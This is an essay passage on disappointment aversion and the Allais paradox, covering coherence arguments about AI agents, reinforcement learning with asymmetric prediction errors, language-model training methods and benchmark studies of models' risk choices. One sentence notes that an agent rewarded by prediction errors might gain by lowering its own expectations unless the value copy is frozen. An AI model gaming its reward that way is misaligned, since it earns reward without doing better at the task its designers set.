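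The limit rules out frivolous distinctions between outcomes. Nobody could justify the Allais choices by treating winning nothing on a Tuesday as a different outcome from winning nothing on a Wednesday, unless the day gave some reason to prefer one to the other. The limit also seems to allow the distinction Thornley wants, at least for people, because disappointment is unpleasant and it is rational to prefer less of it.

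But the limit does not restrict how much worse one outcome may be than the other. If $5 million is worth five times as much as $1 million, d has to be above 39, so the disappointment of drawing the one losing ticket must be as bad as losing more than 39 times the value of the first million. Broome's principle determines whether the two kinds of nothing are different outcomes, but any limit on the size of the difference has to come from a theory of disappointment.

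The limit is least helpful when the agent has no unpleasant feeling but cares how likely it was to win. Applying the limit then requires first deciding whether it is rational to care about that. Allais's supporters and the defenders of independence disagree on this question, so the limit cannot settle their dispute.

Broome's limit also conflicts with how defenders of coherence arguments treat goals. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a Humean as someone who believes no single preference is irrational, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. Broome argues that this middle position is untenable because, if every preference is rational, his limit permits every split between outcomes, and then no combination of preferences is irrational.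 Defenders of coherence arguments about AI take the same middle position, since they accept whatever goals the agent has and object only to how its preferences fit together. They could adopt Broome's limit, but they would then have to call some goals irrational in themselves.

James Dreier proposed a limit that a Humean can accept. Maurice may split the outcomes if he cares which trip he turned down. If he never noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed but did not care about the difference, he is irrational. Mamou doubts that the test works, because an agent might care about some contrast between the options without that contrast causing its circular choices. Baccelli and Mongin consider actual preferences a better guide than Broome's limit, but they doubt that asking an Allais chooser about the split table would produce a useful answer.

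The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, wants no limit on redescribing outcomes. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. Under Broome's limit, x and y are the same outcome, so this person violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz finds that unhelpful because the person is doing exactly what their desires recommend, and he argues that if anything is irrational, it is the desire.

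### Feelings and preferences about what might have happened

A feeling of disappointment is an event in the world. It happens to someone at a particular time and depends on what they believe, and not telling them the result can often prevent it. An agent can also prefer one history to another because of what might have happened, without feeling anything.

In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal rights to it. Whoever goes without will die. Many people think a fair lottery is better than simply giving the kidney to one of them, because the patient who dies will at least have had a chance. Suppose an agent's outcomes record only who gets the kidney, and each outcome is worth 1. The lottery is then also worth 1. To rank the lottery higher, the agent must give some value, say 0.1, to the fact that the patient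 who lost could have won.

Bradley and Stefánsson describe each possibility by what happens together with what would have happened otherwise, so "Bob gets the kidney on heads, and Ann would have got it on tails" differs from "Bob gets the kidney on heads, and would have got it on tails too". An agent can prefer the first to the second and still satisfy Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of an option is the weighted average of the values of the ways it could turn out. They think this improves on Broome's approach, which adds "fair" or "with regret" to an outcome without explaining which feature of the lottery makes that description true.

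Bradley and Stefánsson do not call their agent an expected-utility maximiser. They reserve that term for agents that meet two further conditions. The first, ethical actualism, is that only what actually happens matters. The second, separability, is that the value of what would happen in one circumstance does not depend on what would happen in another. They reject both as requirements of rationality, and they prove that their version of separability has an odd consequence for beliefs. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. Someone who learns that opening the second box would win it can infer that opening the first would not. Separability would forbid this inference because it requires the two facts to be independent.

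Bradley and Stefánsson explain the Allais choices by regret instead of disappointment. On their account, winning nothing is worse for an agent that could have had a sure prize. But regret cannot explain the choices if it is a ticket-by-ticket comparison with the rejected option, as in the theories that Baccelli and Mongin examine. On the losing ticket, the rejected option would have paid $1 million in both pairs, so the regret is the same, whereas the disappointment is much greater in the first pair.

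Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends a theory that needs neither a feeling nor a split outcome. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, getting nothing has the same utility in every gamble, but the agent may care more about how things go in the worse cases. It starts from the utility of the worst prize. For each step up to a better prize, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p² and the three Allais prizes are worth 0, 1 and 2, then the sure million is worth 1 and the other options are worth:

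- First pair, risky option: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Second pair, safer option: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Second pair, riskier option: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent makes the Allais choices because the sure million has a much better worst case than the gamble, whereas both options in the second pair have the same worst case.

We cannot tell from the choices alone whether someone dislikes a feeling or cares about the gamble's overall shape. In the 1970s, some of Allais's followers asked people for their reasons, and Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, would like researchers to do so again. Buchak cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of the 38 participants made the Allais choices, and seven of these explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons that fit disappointment or regret, and three mixed the two kinds. Seven people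 are too few to show which kind of reason is more common, but both seem to exist.

### A charity whose result nobody will learn

A commenter on Ihor's post suggested a way to separate the two. The Allais prizes go to a charity the chooser values, and the chooser never learns what it received, so the losing ticket cannot cause disappointment.

With the earlier utilities, an agent that makes the Allais choices only to avoid feeling disappointed would now maximise expected basic utility and take the riskier option both times. An agent that cares about what might have happened would still take the sure million in the first pair, and so would Buchak's agent, because their reasons don't depend on learning the result. One reader who tried the case still made the Allais choices, while another would have taken the risk both times, at least if the charity already had plenty of money. Thornley liked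 the idea and knew of no study that had used it.

The commenter worried that the answers might reflect how much good extra money would do for a particular charity. That could hide the Allais effect but not produce it, because no assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both Allais choices. Someone who still makes both choices must therefore care about something besides how much the charity receives.

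One could still protect independence by splitting the outcome into "the charity got nothing after a long shot" and "the charity got nothing after a 99% chance of at least a million". These are different histories even if nobody ever learns which one occurred. But the only evidence that the chooser cares about the difference may be the choices that the split is supposed to explain. If the chooser is instead avoiding a feeling of disappointment, hiding the result from them should change their choice, and this can be checked. An artificial agent's choices could also be compared with the result shown and hidden, though whether it has any such feeling is a separate question.

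### The dilemma for the coherence argument

Like Shah, Schwarz accepts that one can make any behaviour fit expected utility theory, but he does not think this counts against the theory. He wants an account of how goals and beliefs should guide action, whatever the goals are. Economists, by contrast, want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over goods and accept that people sometimes depart from the theory. He thinks much of the argument about splitting outcomes is verbal, because the two groups use the same words for different projects.

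The coherence argument has to yield a prediction about what agents will do, so it cannot rely on the philosophers' version alone. If outcomes include what the agent expected or might have had, a disappointment-averse agent maximises expected utility and is no counterexample. But then knowing that an agent maximises expected utility tells us very little about what it will do. For instance, an agent whose outcomes include what it might have had need not rank the options ahead of it in the stable way that Tarsney's framework requires.

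Splitting the outcomes can also remove the sure loss from a money pump. In the trader's first scheme, the naive agent paid 0.002 for each of two swaps and ended up with less on every ticket. If disappointment is a feeling that counts as part of the outcome, the agent ends up better off on the 89 tickets. Had it refused both swaps, it would have expected 1.01, received 1 and felt slightly disappointed, leaving it with 0.992. Because it accepted the first swap and did not foresee that it would swap back, it expected 0.998 and received 0.998. Accepting both swaps is therefore no longer a dominated strategy.

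We can keep the split outcomes and still make predictions if we specify how disappointment depends on the gamble. If k is positive and the same for every choice, the simplified model rules out the reverse of the Allais choices. Schwarz would favour this approach, which keeps the expected-utility rule and restricts the utility function. But the predictions then come from the theory of disappointment, and a coherence argument gives no reason to expect one value of k over another, or any disappointment at all.

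If outcomes are only prizes, the claim that advanced AI agents must maximise expected utility rules out many patterns of choice, including the Allais choices. The disappointment-averse agent makes those choices, so it is a counterexample unless a money pump or some other argument shows that it must lose by its own standards. Whether it must lose depends on how it plans.

Someone who takes this second course must still decide how much detail the prizes should have. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued against Buchak's theory on the grounds that money is itself a gamble over the ways life might go after receiving it. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same decision whether it treats $1 million as a prize or as a gamble with the same expected utility. Buchak's agent may decide differently in the two cases, and so may a disappointment-averse agent. Suppose that every Allais prize is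 equally likely to turn out better or worse than expected by 0.1 units of utility, and that the agent with k = 0.8 includes this variation in the gamble. The "sure" million can now disappoint too, so its value falls to 0.96, while the risky option is worth about 0.963. The agent therefore takes the risk in both pairs, as an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would.

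## Do artificial agents have anything like disappointment?

Many artificial agents learn from the reward prediction error, a number that resembles disappointment when it is negative, meaning that things went worse than expected. Standard training methods use this number to correct the agent's behaviour, but they give the agent no reason to avoid gambles that might turn out worse than expected. An agent develops an aversion to such gambles if it learns more from bad surprises than from good ones, and researchers have built agents that do this.

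### The reward prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step it is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Many methods estimate the value V of each state, which is the average return from that state onwards.

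After each step, the agent can compare its estimate with what happened:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s is the state the agent left and s′ is the state it reached. The reward plus the discounted value of s′ is a better-informed estimate than V(s), the value the agent expected. The prediction error δ is this new estimate minus V(s). The agent then moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the new estimate.

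In the earlier coin toss, which pays 8 in basic utility for heads and 0 for tails, an agent with accurate values expects 4. Its error is +4 after heads and −4 after tails, the same gaps that Loomes and Sugden use. An error can also occur before the agent receives any reward. If the agent learns that the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time, the value of its position drops from 4 to 2, and with no discounting the error is −2.

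Something similar happens in animal brains. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and pause when an expected reward doesn't arrive, as Bellini and colleagues describe.

### Why the error alone creates no aversion

Once an agent's values are accurate, its prediction errors average to zero, because V(s) is by definition the average of r + γV(s′). This is also true of a whole task. If we add up the discounted errors from start to finish, every value in between cancels and leaves

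δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G − V(s₀)

where G is the return and V(s₀) is the value of the starting state. The sum is the gap between result and expectation, and it averages to zero for the same reason that a straight-line D has no effect in the Loomes and Sugden model.

Some methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. To reduce noise, they first subtract a baseline, often V(s). The agent then becomes less likely to repeat an action after a disappointing result, which looks like a punishment for disappointment. But subtracting a baseline B leaves the average adjustment unchanged. If π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ is the rate of change as one adjusts the policy, the baseline contributes on average

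B Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = B ∇Σ π(a) = B ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose the agent takes a sure 5 half the time and the coin toss, which pays 4 on average, the other half. Without a baseline, the average push towards the sure option is 0.25 × 5 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.25. With a baseline of 4.5, it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. The toss's risk doesn't affect the average push in either case, because only its average payoff enters the calculation.

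The baseline also must be the same for every action, whereas Loomes and Sugden's reference point is the average of the lottery the agent chose. If a designer subtracted 5 from the sure option's returns and 4 from the toss's, both would average zero and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

Potential-based reward shaping is another way to reward an agent relative to expectations. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged. If the final state has a potential of zero, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), so they change every policy's return by the same amount.

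Now suppose Φ is a frozen copy of the agent's own value estimates. The shaped reward is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the prediction error. An agent could therefore be rewarded only for good surprises and punished only for bad ones, and its best policy would still be the one that collects the most ordinary reward. The copy has to be frozen because otherwise the agent might gain by lowering its own expectations.

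### Learning more from bad surprises

Suppose that an agent repeatedly faces the same gamble, and that it adjusts its estimate twice as strongly after negative errors as after positive ones:

V ← V + αδ if δ is positive, and V ← V + 2αδ if δ is negative

The estimate settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance, so

expected gain above V = 2 × expected shortfall below V

Gul's rule has 1 + b in place of the 2, so b = 1 here. For the coin toss, the balance is 0.5 × (8 − V) = 2 × 0.5V, which gives V = 2.67. The agent would therefore take a sure 3 over a toss that pays 4 on average. Nobody programmed it to dislike disappointment, but if it chooses by its learned values, it acts as Gul's agent would.

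The convergence theorem by Bellini and colleagues requires the learning rates α to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum, as with the rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With a constant learning rate, the estimate would keep fluctuating.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) describes a broader family of methods in which the agent passes each prediction error through a utility function before learning from it. One such function multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, so κ = 1/3 gives the 2:1 ratio. Another squares the errors and gives negative ones twice the weight. It is convex for gains and concave for shortfalls, like the 1986 function D. An agent using it values a 10% chance of winning as if it were 19%, and a 90% chance as if it were 68%. The agent favours long shots and avoids small risks of missing a likely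 prize, as the students in Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt's data did. However, it measures surprises against the gamble's learned value, as in Gul's model, rather than the average.

Shen and colleagues fitted their method to people's choices in an investment task, and it explained those choices significantly better than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The transformed errors also correlated with activity on brain scans in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward.

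An agent can use expectiles and still be risk-neutral. In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns, for instance by training many predictors that weight good and bad surprises differently. The more weight a predictor gives to bad surprises, the lower its estimate, but a standard agent still picks the action with the highest average return. Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*. Some agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience use a very optimistic expectile to estimate the value of the best available action, although their objective is risk-neutral.

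Patel and colleagues train agents to improve an expectile of the total cost of a task. In a simple test, the agent chooses repeatedly between a risky action, with an average cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safer one, with an average cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two choices left, the safer action is better when b is above about 2.3. On simulated robots, their method achieved higher average rewards and lower variance than an ordinary policy-gradient method and two other risk-sensitive methods. The ordinary method already aims for the highest average reward, so the cautious agent's higher average suggests that the expectile made learning easier as well as changing the agent's objective.

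Designers may want such an objective for reasons unrelated to disappointment. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the expectile's worst-case interpretation to connect risk aversion with robustness, the ability to perform well when the environment differs from the agent's model of it.

### Why the whole lottery needs extra memory

Ordinary reinforcement learning can value a state one step at a time, using only the next reward and the value of the next state, because an average of averages is the overall average. This method fails when the agent is averse to disappointment. In the earlier game with two coins, for instance, Gul's agent valued the game less when it evaluated the tosses one at a time than when it considered only the final result.

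An agent that applies the 2:1 rule at every step learns the lower value. Shen and colleagues define their objective in this nested way. Bellini and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Beggs that reference-dependent learning in multi-step tasks converges to a recursive value, with Gul's rule as a special case. The way its designer divides a task into steps can therefore affect how cautious such an agent becomes.

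Valuing the whole return directly avoids this, but can mean losing the recursion property. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) cites a 2009 theorem that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of results, only the entropic risk measure has this property. That measure ranks gambles as an expected-utility maximiser with an exponential utility function would. Gul's rule with a positive b and the simplified Loomes and Sugden rule with k between 0 and 1 are both convex measures of this kind, so neither can have the property.

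*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two ways to recover a step-by-step method. One is to accept nested values, which no longer depend only on the distribution of final results. The other is to add information to the state. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) takes the second approach, adding a running total of the costs so far.

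In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) use a similar quantity called "stock", which combines a starting amount with the rewards received so far. They prove that adding stock lets step-by-step methods optimise many objectives that depend on the whole distribution of returns. They also trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the starting stock to set its target final score.

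For Gul's rule without discounting, the starting stock can serve as a reference point. If the stock starts at −v, where v is a trial level, it ends the task at the result minus v. The next step is to find the policy with the highest average final stock, after multiplying negative amounts by 1 + b. If that average is above zero, v is too low, and if it is below zero, v is too high. When it is exactly zero, v is the value of the best policy. During the task, the agent has to remember only how far its total is from v.

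An agent following the 1986 model needs more memory, because its reference point must equal the average of the plan it adopts. Besides the reference point, it has to track the average return that the plan requires from the remaining steps. In the two-step Allais draw, an agent that remembered only its reference point of 1 would switch to the gamble, as under the frozen rule. If it also remembers that the rest of the plan must average exactly 1, it keeps to the sure option.

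### Agents rewarded for beating expectations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether it can be useful for an agent's reward to depend on expectations. Their agents moved around a grid with walls, looking for food that gave a reward of 1 per visit. Each agent learned from a weighted mixture of the task's own reward, the reward minus what the agent expected from that action, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration levels, judging the agents only by the task reward they collected.

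| | Task reward only | Expectation term only | Aspiration term only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Most of the improvement comes from the aspiration level. An agent that aspires to 0.9 and finds nothing receives −0.9, so it learns to value places it has visited below those it hasn't, which makes it explore. When the food moves, an agent trained on task reward alone keeps returning to the old location because it has learned to value that location highly. In a small example, that agent valued the old location at 100, an agent with an aspiration level valued it at 5, and an agent with both terms valued it at about 1.

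High aspirations can make an agent perform worse. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, the agent with only an aspiration level learned to take detours to the food. It had given the starting area such a low value that it stayed away from the food to avoid being sent back. Adding the expectation term corrected this and raised the average score from 132 to 145. When agents chose between ten options with nearly equal rewards, an aspiration level lowered the rewards they learned from without improving their choices. When one option was more clearly the best, a standard exploration method did better than any aspiration level, scoring 4,876 against 4,796.

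None of these agents is averse to disappointment in Loomes and Sugden's sense, because the expectation term weights gains and shortfalls equally. Rearranging the learning rule shows that, if w is the weight on the expectation term, an agent that learns only from that term behaves exactly like an ordinary learner with its learning rate multiplied by 1 + w, its discount factor divided by 1 + w and its rewards rescaled. With w = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.495. The agent learns faster and gives less weight to future rewards, but it still ranks one-step gambles by their average reward. Dubey and colleagues report that the expectation term made very little difference in the tasks with no sequence of states, where discounting should not affect the choice.

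They also treat the reward an agent learns from as its momentary happiness, so agents with high aspirations count as successful but unhappy. They present this as a simplifying assumption for comparing their simulations with research on people, and don't claim that it shows what the agents feel.

### Reference levels in the training of language models

Language models also learn from comparisons with a reference level. In group-relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model gives several answers to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average works like subtracting a baseline, except that the average includes the answer's own reward, which makes the expected update slightly smaller but does not change its direction.

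Dividing by the standard deviation can change what the model learns to prefer. In a group of two answers with different rewards, the better one always gets the same positive score and the worse one the same negative score, however large the gap. Training therefore favours the answer that scores higher more often. It favours a sure 5 over a 40% chance of 20, which averages 8, but favours a 60% chance of 6, which averages 3.6, over the sure 5. A disappointment-averse agent with k above 0.625 would also turn down the chance of 20, but no positive k would lead it to take the chance of 6. So the distortion is not an aversion to disappointment, and it weakens as the groups get larger.

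Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. It trains a model on answers that people have marked as good or bad. For each answer, it measures how much more likely the model is to give that answer than it was before this training, and compares that change with the average change across the model's answers. That average is the reference point, so it reflects how far training has moved the model rather than how much reward the model expected.

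The method also lets designers give bad marks more weight than good ones. Suppose bad marks count double and people like a certain kind of answer 60% of the time. Training will make such answers less likely, because it rewards only answers that people like more than two-thirds of the time. An expected-utility maximiser would also avoid these answers if a bad mark lowered its utility twice as much as a good mark raised it. The weighting resembles disappointment aversion but does not violate independence, because a bad mark counts the same whether the answer had a 10% or a 99% chance of a good mark.

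These methods therefore use reference levels mainly to shape learning. Levine cautions that trained agents often do not adopt their reward as a goal, so even if a designer added a real penalty for disappointment, the model might not come to prefer avoiding it. A model might also pick up an aversion to disappointment from human writing without any such penalty, so one has to examine its choices as well as its training.

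There is some evidence that language models track how well they are doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call "value neurons", were enough to predict whether a model would answer correctly, even before it began to write. Other neurons, called "dopamine neurons", track changes in the chance of success during an answer. Their activity peaks at unexpected progress and dips at errors in reasoning.

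When Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75% to an average of 20% across the four layers they tried. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Switching off the value neurons hardly changed factual recall, which suggests that they matter specifically for reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this causal evidence as preliminary because the result might partly reflect how strongly the chosen neurons are activated in general.

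A model can register a setback without preferring to avoid the risk of one. To find such a preference, researchers would have to test whether a model turns down gambles because they might produce these troughs, or whether bad surprises affect its later choices more than equally large good ones. Xu and colleagues tested neither, and they named the neurons by analogy with the brain.

### Where the 1986 model does not fit

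Loomes and Sugden used "disappointment" to mean something people experience. Nobody has established that an artificial agent experiences it, and a negative prediction error is not enough evidence, because the same arithmetic can update any running average. Their formula can still describe the choices of an agent that feels nothing, but the penalty for outcomes that fall short of expectations then needs some other source.

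It is also unclear which expectation should be the reference point. Suppose a coding agent succeeded at 70% of its tasks during training. Its users give it harder tasks, and it succeeds at 40% of them. After reading the code for its current task, it estimates its chance of success at 20%. If success is worth 1 and k = 0.8, the penalty for failure is 0.56, 0.32 or 0.16, depending on which figure is the reference point. During training, the expectation may come from a separate network that estimates values, but developers usually leave that network out of the deployed model. Group-relative training may use no such network, only the average score of a few answers.

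Whether the agent breaks independence depends on its reference point. If the 70% from training stays fixed as the reference point, the agent has an ordinary utility function with an extra penalty for failure, so it maximises expected utility. To reproduce the Allais choices as Loomes and Sugden explain them, the agent must form a new expectation for each option it considers and count any shortfall from it against that option.

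Standard training objectives contain no penalty for disappointment, since they reward the agent for its average return. The simplest way to add one is to make the agent learn more from bad surprises than from good ones, but this leads to Gul's rule applied step by step, not to the 1986 formula. A designer who wanted an agent to follow that formula over a whole task would have to add the penalty to the objective and give the agent the extra memory it needs to plan with it.

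## Do language models choose between gambles as the model predicts?

No study appears to have isolated disappointment aversion in a language model. Some models have violated the independence axiom in Allais-type tests, but the cause could not be identified from those tests. Recent reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mostly choose the option that pays more on average, which suggests that they penalise disappointment little, if at all. A few capable models are still cautious, but curved utility or distorted probabilities could explain their caution as well as disappointment aversion could.

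### Tests of the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026). For completeness, they asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted a changed choice as a violation. For transitivity, they asked models to compare each pair of three options. For continuity, they raised the gamble's chance of the better prize from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points and checked whether the model switched to the gamble only once. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not.

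Their independence test provides little evidence about disappointment aversion. They told the models to maximise money, and the example they print is a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option dominates the second, so a disappointment-averse agent with k of at most 1 would also choose it.

A separate test by Tak and colleagues is more informative. The models chose between a sure sum and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a prize, whose average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. With reasoning turned on, the smallest Qwen3 model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. An agent with k = 0.8 and utility proportional to money would have refused every one of these gambles. Even with a 70% chance of winning, disappointment would reduce the gamble's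 value by 24%, and its average payoff was at most 15% above the sure sum.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines 23 models and 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence, such as receiving a pet parrot. The models had to choose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. They estimated the utility of lotteries over those outcomes in the same way and compared each estimate with the lottery's expected utility. The average gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

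This design has an advantage over most others. It estimates utilities from choices between outcomes rather than gambles, so curved utility cannot by itself create a gap between a lottery's value and the average utility of its outcomes. Disappointment could, by pulling the lottery's value below that average. But the reported gap is an average of absolute differences, so it does not show whether the models valued lotteries too low, as disappointment aversion implies, or too high.

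### Allais-type gambles

The most direct evidence on independence comes from older language models. In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* reported that a version of GPT-3.5 violated independence on the Allais gambles, but in the opposite direction from people. The simplified Loomes and Sugden model cannot produce that pattern with any positive k.

In a 2025 preprint, Puutio and Do gave Allais-type lotteries to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek. This was one of four tests, which together used 1,600 answers. On average, the models violated independence 36% of the time. Puutio and Do compare this with human irrationality, but random variation between answers could produce a similar figure. If a model chose the safer option just over three-quarters of the time in each pair, and its answers were independent of each other, about 36% of its paired answers would violate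 independence. The violations would be evidence of disappointment aversion only if the Allais choices clearly outnumbered the reverse ones.

A more thorough approach is to map a language model's preferences over all lotteries with the same three prizes. Each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners represent getting one of the prizes for sure. If the language model maximises expected utility, the lines joining lotteries it considers equally good are straight and parallel. In Gul's model they are straight but not parallel, and in Loomes and Sugden's they can curve. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) maps the preferences of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, in this way. The map resembled neither expected utility nor a version of prospect theory with fixed parameters. The researchers did not compare it with a disappointment model, though their data could be used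 to do so.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason in writing first. All twelve rejected dominated investments, ranked the rest consistently, and were averse to risk. Reordering the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The effect of adding a worse option violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

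### Newer models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, which they varied in order, wording and presentation. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its average payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues think their gambles brought out people's departures from the theory, however. Reordering the options or describing gains as losses strongly affected the conversational models but hardly changed the reasoning models' choices.

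They also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This made every model behave less like a payoff maximiser, though the effect on reasoning models was modest. The list was the model's only evidence about the odds, so a change in its choices could reflect a different estimate of the odds rather than an effect of expectations formed by experience.

In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues tested nine models, most of them recent, in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In the basic question, the model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an imaginary currency, and a sure amount. They raised the sure amount one token at a time to find where the model switched to it. A score of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral, because it means the model switched between 9 and 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

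Several models became more cautious when the tokens were for a human. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.10 when choosing for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a human. Kimi K3 scored 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference between recipients.

In more realistic scenarios, most models again chose the option with the higher average, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13. In one, it chose a sure return for a teachers' pension fund over a riskier fund that it noted paid more on average, explaining that a shortfall could lead to pension cuts. In another, it accepted a low but certain level of autonomy, explaining that it did not value autonomy for its own sake. Neither reason has to do with falling short of an expectation. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reveal what produced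 the choice.

### Three explanations for the same caution

Suppose that a model values the 50% chance of 20 tokens at 8 tokens, roughly as Opus 5 did for a human. Three different agents would do this:

- One has a curved utility function, in which utility is proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.76.
- One distorts probabilities and treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%.
- One is averse to disappointment, with k = 0.4. The gamble averages 10 and has an expected shortfall of 5, so its value is 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 8.

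Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do rule out some simple versions. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Sonnet 5 applied to the gamble grew from 10% to 24%. The expected shortfall in gambles of this form is always a quarter of the average payoff, so k would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.96 if utility were proportional to money. A fixed k therefore cannot explain the change without curved utility. A simple power function cannot explain it either, because it implies the same percentage discount at every stake.

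Varying the odds of a single prize does not distinguish disappointment aversion from distorted probabilities or curved utility. Under the simplified Loomes and Sugden formula, a chance p of a prize, and otherwise nothing, is worth p − kp(1 − p) times the prize's utility. An agent that distorts probabilities would give the same answers if it treated p as this smaller number. With k = 0.8, a 50% chance counts as 30% and a 90% chance as 83%. Tak and colleagues fitted a curve of this general shape when they prompted a model to express fear. They interpreted it as a distortion of probability, but it could equally reflect disappointment aversion. Curved utility can have the same effect, since an agent with a square-root utility function values a 50% chance of a prize the same as a quarter of the prize for certain.

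Allais pairs can rule out curved utility, but they cannot separate the other two explanations, because Buchak's agent makes the Allais choices without any disappointment. With her example of r(p) = p², that agent ranks every gamble exactly as Kőszegi and Rabin's agent does when the latter counts losses twice as much as gains and has come to expect the gamble it chooses. Choices between fully described gambles therefore could not tell those two agents apart.

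Gambles with three or more outcomes can distinguish Loomes and Sugden's rule from this kind of distortion. The earlier coin toss between a sure 0.3 and an even chance of winning 1 is worth 0.28 under their rule with k = 0.8, but 0.25 to an agent that distorts probabilities by the formula above. Such differences are small, though, and other distortions might produce similar ones. A more convincing test would keep the gamble the same and change only what the model had been led to expect.

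In the closest study so far, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had ten models rate how winning or losing money in a 50:50 gamble would feel, and had models choose between such gambles and sure amounts. When models rated each outcome separately, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. This difference mostly disappeared in their choices, and a model's ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than the sums of money did. Marks and Vollberg did not vary the odds, so they could not check whether models rate winning nothing as worse after a 99% chance of winning than after a 1% chance. Even if models do, the ratings might not affect their choices.

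### Does the model choose or repeat?

Many textbooks include the Allais gambles and the standard answers to them, and those textbooks may be in a model's training data. A model might therefore make the Allais choices because people are known to make them, or avoid them because the problem resembles one in its training data. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by altering well-known gambles, while *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes one of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions, a choice between a sure $5 and a 0.1% chance of $5,000.

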